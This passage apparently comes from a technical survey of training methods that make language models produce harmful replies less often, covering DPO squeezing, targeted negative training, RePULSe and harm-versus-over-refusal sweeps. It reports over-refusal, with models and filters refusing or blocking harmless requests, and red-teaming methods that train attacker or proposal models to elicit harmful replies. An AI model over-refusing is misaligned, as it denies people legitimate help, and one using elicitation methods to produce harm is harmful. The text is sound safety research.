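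The four-reply example cannot reproduce this, because there each reply has a logit of its own. A real model computes logits from shared numbers. It summarises the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 1), "Never" has (1, 2) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). The difference between the first two is (0, −1). A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. "No" has pulled ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained on both. The part that "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out of the update, and what is left may have little to do with disagreeing. (Training also changes the token vectors,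 which this sketch leaves out.)

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing refusals, the model wrote two replies and a judge model marked which were refusals. The researchers preferred refusals to replies that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. Training on these pairs with DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data rewarded only refusing, so a competing goal doesn't explain the drop.

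The models already refused most of the prompts, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both replies were refusals. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one, and some of the lost probability went to compliance. Training only on pairs in which both replies complied had the same effect.

### Choosing the pairs

To find the damaging pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). For each reply, add up the model's hidden embeddings over all its token positions, and call the totals H₊ for the preferred reply and H₋ for the rejected one. Then

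CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊.

A high score means that the rejected reply overlaps heavily with the preferred one. They ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Without exception, groups with higher scores had larger drops in the probability of their preferred replies. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other predicted almost nothing about these drops. Because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected reply is longer, they adjust it for length before filtering.

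The filter keeps only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, and with it DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent worked as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred reply also prevented the fall, though with smaller gains. So did using human-labelled replies from a varied set of models. Discarding at least 85 percent of the data is wasteful, but a cruder filter may give much of the benefit, since the highest-scoring pairs were mostly two refusals or two compliant replies, which a developer can drop using the judge's labels alone.

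Distinct pairs may cause squeezing, because when a rejected reply differs sharply from the preferred one, the model often already separates the two well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives". DPO reduces its updates on such pairs, but not by enough. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports gains on reasoning tasks from rejected solutions written to look as convincing as correct ones.

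These findings are compatible if the rejected reply must differ from the preferred one in the respect that matters and also be something the model might produce. A threat and a calm email, both sampled from the current model, meet both conditions. Two refusals are too close in meaning, and a crude insult copied from a web forum may be something the model is unlikely to write.

### When negative updates help

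*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training models only by penalising their wrong answers made them more likely to solve a problem, whether they had one attempt or many. Rewarding only correct answers improved the first attempt but made the answers less varied, which hurt performance when the model had many attempts. The paper attributes the gains from penalties to probability moving from wrong steps to other plausible steps that the model already favours.

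That is the same redistribution that produces squeezing, and the threshold rule shows why the outcome differs. Suppose a model divides its probability equally among N tokens and training penalises one. The sum of squares is 1/N, which equals the penalised token's probability, so the threshold is zero and every other token gains. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, prove a similar result. To prepare for this effect, they fine-tune the model on up to 64 different solutions to each problem before reinforcement learning. Wrong answers to hard problems are common and have many alternatives, whereas a threat with a probability of 5 percent, next to a refusal at 60 percent, is uncommon and has one dominant alternative.

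It is less clear how well one-step arithmetic predicts a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, calculated at each saved checkpoint whether the negative part of the update moved the model towards or away from the replies it gave once fully trained. With NPO, which has only a negative part, the update moved the model towards those replies throughout, so negative updates alone can steer a model to particular replies. With DPO, the result depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On prompts from a different dataset, the negative part at first moved the model away from the final replies and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly offset the positive part.

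The researchers conclude that extrapolating from a single negative update is a misleading way to explain DPO or PPO. They found that DPO's answers got worse when they removed the negative part early in training, even though that part was then working against the final replies. A version of DPO that starts with the positive part and gradually shifts to the negative part beat standard DPO on general helpfulness. The NPO result suggests that squeezing is still a reasonable prediction for an unlikelihood loss used alone. When that loss is combined with a loss on good replies, a developer has to measure where the probability goes.

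### Gating the negative update

If the harm comes from pushing on replies that are already improbable, training can stop pushing on them. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected reply's term in the DPO loss by

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 · (s − 0.10))),

where s is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. For "Watch your back", s starts at 0.37 and the gate is practically 1. When the threat's probability has fallen to 0.1 percent, s is 0.10 and the gate is one half. At about 0.01 percent, s is 0.05 and less than a tenth of the push remains. Unlike NPO's multiplier, the gate depends on how improbable the reply's tokens are now, not on how far the reply has fallen since training began.

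The table gives average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, trained on general preference data.

| Method | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| Fine-tuning on both replies, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

Ordinary DPO achieved a large gap but lowered the log-probability of preferred replies by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely. Ren's remedy did not lessen this decline. With the gate, preferred replies instead became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Cal-DPO, an existing variant that ties the gap to a fixed target, did nearly as well without a gate. The decline under DPO varied widely between models, and on the same data it was only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

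Mouiche and Bahi treat a smaller fall in the likelihood of rejected replies as a success, but a developer trying to suppress threats wants that likelihood to fall. In Pythia-410M it still fell by 7.31 with the gate, which is ample, compared with 26.35 without it. In LLaMA-7B it fell by 0.88 under DPO, but rose slightly, by 0.08, under the gated version that scored best on the paper's measure. The threshold of 0.10 therefore needs tuning against the harm rate, which Mouiche and Bahi did not measure. They also did not combine the gate with an explicit KL penalty. The evidence that gating improves actual answers comes from 30 prompts, on which model judges preferred gated versions in 52 to 69 percent of comparisons.

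### Targeted Negative Training

Gating limits the damage but doesn't specify where the removed probability should go. Targeted Negative Training, from Zhang and colleagues, specifies this for every token. Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible replies, but one pass through the network gives the probability of every possible next token at each position of a text, so the method can compute an exact target at each position.

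1. The original model writes an output for each training input.
2. A person, rule or classifier marks the unwanted tokens.
3. The frozen original and the model in training both process the output, which gives two full distributions at each position.
4. Where a token is marked, the target is the original distribution with that token set to zero and the rest rescaled. Everywhere else, the target is the original distribution unchanged.
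5. Training reduces the divergence between the model and the target, summed over all positions, with the weight α on the marked ones.

The divergence can be forward KL, with the target first, or reverse KL, with the model first. With forward KL and α at 1, the first step at a marked position is identical to an unlikelihood step and causes the same squeezing. Later, once the most likely token has risen above its target, forward KL pulls it back, while unlikelihood has no way to correct it. Reverse KL would be infinite for a target of zero, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.000001 to every target probability and rescale. With this adjustment, reverse KL pushes down the logit of an unwanted token at 5 percent about ten times as hard as forward KL does, and at 0.1 percent about seven times as hard.

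Rescaling token by token only approximates the minimal targeted update for whole replies. In the threat "Watch your back", the original model gives "back" a probability of 0.80 after "Watch your". If the annotator marks only "back", all its probability moves to other continuations of "Watch your", which become five times as likely. The whole-reply KL divergence is 0.10 nats, compared with 0.051 for the minimal update. Marking "Watch" instead gives about the same divergence but also removes "Watch your step". Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that an unwanted phrase is unwanted from its first token, which is reasonable when good replacements begin differently. They point out that earlier work on estimating whether an unfinished text will turn out acceptable could supply better targets.

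### Results on toxicity and hallucination

The main experiments used T5 base, a model with 220 million parameters. One version wrote replies to online comments, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2 percent of the replies. The other summarised news articles, and 21.3 percent of its summaries named a person, place or other entity that was not in the article. The researchers compared their method with negative likelihood and unlikelihood, each combined with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Without the ordinary training, the text became incoherent after a few steps.

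They measured similarity to the original model's outputs with BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences, with 100 for identical text. They also counted two obvious faults: words repeated several times and question marks ("??") in the middle of sentences. The table compares the methods after each had cut toxicity by at least 75 percent.

| Training on marked tokens | Training on other tokens | Toxic replies | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
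|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Ordinary | 1.8% | 14 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary | 1.7% | 37 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, forward KL | Ordinary | 1.8% | 34 | 36 | 1 |
| Targeted, reverse KL | Reverse KL | 1.4% | 56 | 34 | 3 |
| Targeted, reverse KL | Forward KL | 1.0% | 60 | 21 | 3 |
| Targeted, forward KL | Forward KL | 1.9% | 61 | 33 | 3 |

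The 1,122 stray question marks seem to result from squeezing, which moved probability from toxic words to a token that nobody had checked. Replacing unlikelihood with a target on the marked tokens reduced the question marks to 1 but did not make the outputs more similar to the original model's. Training the unmarked tokens to match the original model's full distribution, instead of the sampled token alone, increased similarity, raising BLEU from 34 to 61. A developer who keeps an unlikelihood loss could probably get much of this BLEU gain by adding a KL term on the acceptable text.

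The same classifier marked the toxic tokens and scored the results, and it is not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 66 out of 100. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute rates.

The hallucination results are weaker. At a 75 percent cut, the comparison includes only one targeted version, which used reverse KL on marked tokens and ordinary training elsewhere. It had a BLEU score of 49 and produced 67 stray question marks, while unlikelihood had a BLEU score of 50 and produced 324. The versions that best preserve the original outputs have trouble reaching the deepest cuts. Both methods still did better than fine-tuning on data without hallucinated summaries, which left hallucinations in 13.6 percent of summaries and had a BLEU score of 48.

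On a PaLM-2 model with 1 billion parameters, the targeted versions preserved more of the original summaries than the older losses for reductions in hallucination of up to 50 percent. Beyond that point, the targeted versions reduced hallucination further only with difficulty. The older losses continued to reduce it and kept the summaries closer to the originals, but with many more obvious faults. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a better model is harder to update. The experiments included no larger model, so the method's value for current chat models is uncertain, particularly where a developer needs the remaining probability to be far below half the starting rate.

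The method also needs a second model in memory during training and labels for individual tokens, which take more work to produce than a verdict on the whole reply. A developer who has only such verdicts will do better with reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When token labels are available, the targets are easy to update, because setting the marked tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest gives the same result in any order. A developer who discovers a new kind of threat after training can therefore mark it and train again without revising the earlier labels.

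## Reaching harmful outputs too rare to appear in training samples

A developer can label a new kind of threat only after seeing an example. On-policy training has the same limitation, because it directly penalises a harmful reply only when the model samples it, and such samples become rarer as suppression improves. Training can make an unsampled reply less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of other replies or penalising similar ones.

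### Why on-policy training stalls

Suppose training has reduced the threat's probability to one in a million, and each step samples 8,000 replies. A threat then appears on average about once every 125 steps, and on the other 124, no update directly reduces its probability. If people then use the model a billion times, it will write about a thousand threats. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use turns improbable events into eventual certainties.

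Averaged over many steps, the gradient lowering the threat's logit is roughly equal to the threat's probability. At a step size of 0.1, halving a probability of one in a million takes about ten million steps, or 80 billion samples. Real networks can need fewer, since penalising one threat also affects similar ones.

Small tests also miss rare threats. If one reply in a million contains a threat, a test of 10,000 replies has a 1 percent chance of including one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a test was to produce harm. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many prompts. Developers can use such forecasts to anticipate rare harm, but they still need examples of it for training.

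### Harsher penalties and the worst fraction of outcomes

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward of bad replies further. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tested this as a comparison for their method, RePULSe, in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They replaced each reward r with r − c · e^(−κr), where c and κ are positive constants. With c at 1 and κ at 0.5, a reward of 5 falls only to about 4.92, while a reward of −5 falls to about −17.

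A wider gap in reward lowers the residual probability at the KL-penalised optimum, but it doesn't help training reach that optimum, because the threat still appears only once in 125 steps. When it does appear, the update is larger and noisier. A false alarm from the judge also has a larger effect.

Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to bad outcomes. The usual one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) motivate this approach in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* by explaining that very safe replies can offset harmful ones when training limits only the average harm.

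Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They began with a model already fine-tuned on good text and at first trained it on every sampled reply, so that it would learn from successful ones. They then gradually discarded the better replies until only the worst fraction remained. On film reviews with very negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4. These gains were on difficult prompts, which pose a different problem from rare harmful replies to ordinary prompts.

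Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M with the same method on different fractions. The table shows the average score over the worst 20 percent and the worst 80 percent of replies. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Replies used in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
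| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Concentrating on the worst replies improved both safety scores but lowered the broader average on film reviews. The proposed method trains one model whose caution a user can adjust afterwards. It nearly matched separately trained models and was also tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The smallest fraction in these experiments was a tenth, which is far too large for a threat that appears once in a million samples. If the threat gets a reward of 0, everything else gets 1, and the threat's probability p is below a tenth, then the average reward over the worst tenth is 1 − 10p. The objective multiplies the push against the threat by ten, as a harsher penalty would, but doesn't make the threat appear more often in the samples. To concentrate on the worst one in a million, training would have to discard 999,999 of every million samples.

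### Searching for prompts

Red-teaming means searching for prompts that produce harmful replies. If a prompt raises the probability of a threat to 10 percent, a batch of 8,000 replies to it contains about 800 threats, which is plenty to train on.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this search part of training. One model both writes the hostile prompts and answers them, while a reward model scores the results, so the attacks adapt as the defence improves. Across five Llama and Qwen models and 14 benchmarks, the method improved the safety of RLHF-trained models by up to 95 percent. The researchers also prove that the model answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can gain by changing its strategy alone.

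Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study failures that arise by chance when a model samples its reply, even to a harmless prompt. They point out that finding a prompt that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Training on such prompts reduces harm on other prompts only if what the model learns generalises. Zhao and colleagues note that adversarial training still samples replies from the model itself, so it misses replies that are rare even after a hostile prompt.

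### How RePULSe searches for replies

RePULSe keeps the prompts as they are and trains a second model to find bad replies to them. Each training step has five parts:

1. The second model, called the proposal, writes several replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, and the proposal is updated to write low-reward replies that the main model might also write.
3. Each reply gets an importance weight, which corrects for the difference between the proposal and the intended target distribution.
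4. The main model writes its own replies, and the software computes an ordinary reinforcement learning loss from them.
5. One update to the main model combines that loss with a penalty on the weighted replies from the proposal.

The target distribution reverses the sign of the reward in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, and starts from the current model instead of the reference model:

σ(y) = π(y) · e^(−κ · r(y)) / Z.

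Here κ sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. (The paper calls this β and writes the KL weight as 1/β.) Suppose acceptable replies earn a reward of 1, threats earn 0, and the total probability of a threat is one in a million. With κ at 15, threats make up 77 percent of the target. Because the target follows the current model, it favours the bad replies that the model is still most likely to write.

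The proposal is a complete language model, which can start as a copy of the main one. It is trained to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(σ ‖ q), between the target σ and the proposal q. This heavily penalises a proposal that misses part of the target, so it encourages coverage of many kinds of harm. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the underlying loss, contrastive twist learning. The loss raises the probability of replies with large weights and subtracts a matching term for replies that are already likely under the proposal. Without that term, a batch of identical replies would make that reply still more likely, and the proposal could narrow to a few texts.

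A reply's raw importance weight is π(y) · e^(−κ · r(y)) / q(y). Dividing each raw weight by the total for its prompt makes the weights sum to one. Suppose we sample two different threats and a refusal from the proposal q.

| Reply | Main model's probability | Proposal's probability | Raw weight, in millionths | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.0000008 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.78 |
| Threat B | 0.0000002 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
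| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The proposal writes threat B twice as often as threat A, although the main model is four times as likely to write A. The weights correct this imbalance, so most of the penalty falls on A.

The combined loss is

(reinforcement learning loss) + α · (average of log π(y) over the target σ).

The second term is the negative likelihood loss. Zhao and colleagues chose it over unlikelihood because unlikelihood pushes improbable tokens down only weakly. In the example, with α at 0.1 and accurate sampling from the target, this term lowers the threats' combined logit by about 0.077 per unit of step size, compared with 0.000001 from average reward alone.

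Negative likelihood can badly damage a model when it keeps penalising a fixed dataset, but here the penalty fades. Once threats fall to one in a hundred million replies, they make up only 3 percent of the target. The rest are acceptable replies in the model's usual proportions, and the updates to their probabilities almost cancel. This assumes that all acceptable replies earn the same reward. If they don't, the target shifts to those with the lowest reward. In the experiments, the proposal produced harmful replies to harmful prompts and tended towards nonsense on harmless ones.

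### A toy experiment and the price of going further

Zhao and colleagues first trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a". Replies had at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted a reply as bad if it contained a token from a short list of mostly swear words. Because the replies were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad reply exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

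RLOO and PPO lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and finished far below both, with almost the same average reward. However, these runs had no KL penalty, and the RePULSe model's typical replies had degenerated into phrases such as "member member". With a KL weight of 10, replies were varied again, and RePULSe reached lower probabilities of bad replies than the harsher-penalty method at similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

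The paper sketches a proof that, with a KL penalty, suppressing harmful outputs beyond a certain point must lower the return. Among the distributions that achieve the highest possible return, one has the least probability of harm, and that probability is above zero if the reference model's was. Any distribution with a still lower probability of harm must have a lower return, because otherwise it would have been the optimum.

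The earlier identity implies that moving from the optimum π* to π loses β · KL(π ‖ π*) of return. Removing all the remaining harm therefore loses at least −β · log(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability of harmful output under π*. In the running example with β at 0.5, ρ is 0.7 percent and the minimum loss is about 0.0035, which is tiny on a scale where an acceptable reply earns 1.

### Results on two chat models

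The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them hostile. The thresholds for harm are deliberately strict, so they miss some harmful replies but rarely count an irrelevant one as harmful.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Harmful if reward is below | −5 | −7 |
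| KL weight (1/β in the paper) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test replies per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. They plotted average return against the rate of harmful replies for many settings and drew each method's frontier, which consists of the settings that no other setting of that method beats on both measures.

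RePULSe improved the frontier at the lower rates of harm for SmolLM and overall for Llama. It also outperformed a method that used the same combined loss but drew its low-reward samples from the main model, which indicates that the learned proposal matters. RePULSe's lead grew when all methods made the same number of updates. An α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, since higher values reduced return too much and lower ones suppressed harmful outputs too little.

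Another test used the models' gradients to build an adversarial suffix for each of ten prompts. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 replies fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, though ten prompts are too few to measure the size of the effect.

These results support the method for moderately rare harmful replies. As a second measure of harm, the researchers averaged the worst 0.01 percent of SmolLM's replies and the worst 0.3 percent of Llama's, because those replies had rewards similar to those below the thresholds. The harmful replies were therefore probably hundreds or thousands of times more common than one in a million. As in the Quark experiments, the same scorer supplied both the reward and the test results.

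### Limits and later work

RePULSe's advantage depends on training long enough that further ordinary updates bring little benefit. Training takes longer to converge at lower KL weights, where RePULSe after two passes through the prompts could beat other methods after two passes but was far behind those methods after four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win eventually with more computation, but they did not test this.

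The proposal is also a security risk because training makes it produce harmful text on request. The experimental models were too weak to do much damage, but a capable proposal could do serious harm if someone stole or leaked it. A developer should guard it at least as carefully as the main model, or delete it after training.

Starting from a safer model creates another difficulty, because a proposal copied from a model that almost never writes threats has few threats to learn from. Graded rewards help, since a rude reply that scores slightly below a polite one still indicates which direction to take, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives no such guidance. In limited tests, a target that cut off at the reward threshold did worse than the graded one, possibly for this reason.

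In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested ways to find rare replies using yes-or-no labels. They sampled a billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B and built 21 tasks, such as finding replies that contain profanity. The target replies had probabilities from about 10 percent down to one in 100,000. No method both used little compute and produced the behaviour the way the model itself does. With the same compute, contrastive twist learning did worse than fine-tuning on rare replies collected by brute-force sampling. Most of its poor results came from failed runs on the rarest tasks, where it found few examples to learn from. Their version of the method trained a small add-on network without graded rewards, so the results are a warning about RePULSe's proposal but don't test it directly.

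They also tried models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but only with methods that need no training, such as a system prompt asking for the behaviour. The resulting samples were still far from the model's own rare replies. This matters for suppression because penalising text the model would hardly ever write can cause squeezing without removing the harm users would see.

Other work from 2026 estimates how often rare outputs occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then reweighted its replies. With 500 samples, this method could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues instead changed the model's weights, guided by a graded signal that requires no examples of the event. They tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on events as rare as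 one in a billion. For the rarest group, in which particular tokens appeared in the text, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. This method might supply RePULSe with a better proposal, but they used it only to estimate probabilities, not to train a model to avoid the outputs it found.

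## Measuring the cost to general capability and choosing the strengths

A smaller β or a larger α usually removes more harmful output, but it also changes more of the model's other behaviour. No formula predicts the size of those changes in a real network, so developers train at several strengths, measure the results and choose one.

### Running a sweep

1. Train a model at each of several widely spaced strengths, such as β at 2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and repeat the promising runs with other random seeds. If the loss has both an unlikelihood term and a KL term, vary α and β together.
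2. Set aside test prompts that no run trains on: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks.
3. Measure the harm rate on the first group, over-refusal on the second, and accuracy and fluency on the third. Measure KL divergence from the reference model on each group separately, and score the reference model too.
4. Discard every run that some other run beats on every measure. The runs that remain form the frontier.
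5. Set a limit on each cost, choose from the frontier, and test the chosen run on fresh prompts, because the best score among many runs is partly luck.

KL should be measured separately on harmful and ordinary prompts because the intended amount differs between them. For the half-written threat that the reference model completes 90 percent of the time, removing exactly that completion takes 2.3 nats of KL, all of it intended. On a request for a soup recipe, the divergence should be close to zero.

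The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Run | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Task accuracy | Perplexity | KL on harmless prompts, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.0% | 2% | 70% | 12.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 2 | 3.2% | 2% | 70% | 12.0 | 0.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 0.9% | 3% | 69% | 12.2 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 0.20% | 6% | 68% | 12.6 | 0.15 |
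| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.01 | 0.10% | 38% | 61% | 14.0 | 0.90 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | 1.2% | 4% | 68% | 12.9 | 0.10 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 0.15% | 9% | 66% | 13.5 | 0.30 |

The model trained with β = 0.01 gives one fewer harmful reply per 1,000 harmful requests than the model trained with β = 0.1, but it refuses 320 more of every 1,000 harmless requests. A developer who looked only at the harm rate would still choose β = 0.01.

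The run with α = 1 can be ruled out because β = 0.5 beats it on all five measures. Everything else is on the frontier, including the untrained reference model, so choosing among them requires a further criterion. If the developer will accept at most 0.5 percent harmful replies, 7 percent over-refusal and a three-point loss in accuracy, only β = 0.1 meets all three limits.

Sampling error can put a run on the frontier by mistake. In a test of 10,000 replies, the run with β = 0.1 would produce about 20 harmful ones and the run with α = 10 about 15. Two equally safe models would differ by that much in nearly half of such tests. If the developer treats the two harm rates as tied, β = 0.1 is better on every other measure, so α = 10 also falls off the frontier.

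### Harm and over-refusal in real models

Finished models differ in the same way as the invented runs. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, which consists mainly of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
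|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Falcon has the best harm score, 0.16 points better than Qwen's, but it refuses about twelve times as many harmless prompts. Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and is still unsafe. Across the models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.032, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

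The harm rate is also harder to measure than the over-refusal rate. When a second model judged the same replies, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harm rates correlated at only 0.356. On hate-speech prompts, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. A developer should therefore score every run in a sweep with the same judge, and check that a second judge ranks them in the same order.

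A low refusal rate can be misleading too. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on questions from biological research, includes 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused these prompts at least 95 percent of the time, while seven refused them between 9 and 73 percent of the time. If a model in the second group answers every legitimate question, that may be because it answers nearly every question, including harmful ones.

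In current commercial models, the refusals users see depend on filters as well as training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for its Claude models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Yet according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of its tasks to an older model, most of them science questions. Anthropic later reduced the filters' false alarms for Fable 5.1 but accepted that they would still block some harmless uses. To measure how much suppression training reduces a model's usefulness, developers should test the model with its filters switched off.

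### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

The near-zero correlation holds across models from different developers, but within one training run, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to handle over 90 percent of harmful prompts safely, but they also came to refuse over 20 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Partway through training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" reached about 10 percent.

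This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. To a first approximation, training on one prompt changes the reply to another in proportion to the similarity of their gradients, the directions in which each would move the parameters. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes had highly similar gradients throughout training. Each time the model learned to refuse a harmful prompt, it therefore became more likely to refuse look-alikes such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

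Before the safety training, Lu and colleagues freeze the later layers and train the earlier ones to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. The table compares this remedy with four alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Look-alikes answered (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts handled safely | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Preferred to ordinary safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 34% | 95% | 71% | 50.0% |
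| Look-alikes added to its data | 53% | 95% | 72% | 49.9% |
| Surgical (edits internal activity) | 71% | 93% | 71% | 35.7% |
| SCANS (edits internal activity) | 50% | 94% | 70% | 45.5% |
| Separating the prompts first | 71% | 94% | 70% | 45.8% |

Surgical and the new method score almost the same on the first three measures. Only the last column, where a model judge compared written answers, shows how much worse Surgical made the replies. A multiple-choice test would not have detected this, because a model can pick the right option and still write badly. The new method also does some harm, and on Llama-3-8B it lowered accuracy on one science test from 45 to 39 percent.

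Adding look-alikes to the training data was the easiest remedy, and on this model it did not worsen results on the other measures. It helped much less on the other two models. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the argument about gradients applies equally to a reward or an unlikelihood loss.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of capability from safety training the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the term to two 2022 papers on RLHF, one by Bai and colleagues and one by Ouyang and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax, which found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss. *SAVeR²*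 (2026) uses a definition that is more useful for a sweep, in which the tax is the fall in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, and is zero if performance holds or improves.

The loss is often concentrated in a few abilities. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 82.2 to 65.5. Its MMLU score fell by only two points, and its truthfulness score rose by almost five. The average over the four tests fell from 73.0 to 69.1, much less than the mathematics score. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K under the same treatment. Developers should set a separate limit on the loss for each test, and include tests of the abilities their users depend on.

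Recent work attributes much of the safety tax to the training data. Developers often train a reasoning model to be safe on examples written by a different model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote such examples to resemble the trained model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher than with the original examples for one dataset and 21.2 percent higher for another, while safety was maintained. Reasoning declined more when the training data was further from the model's own distribution.

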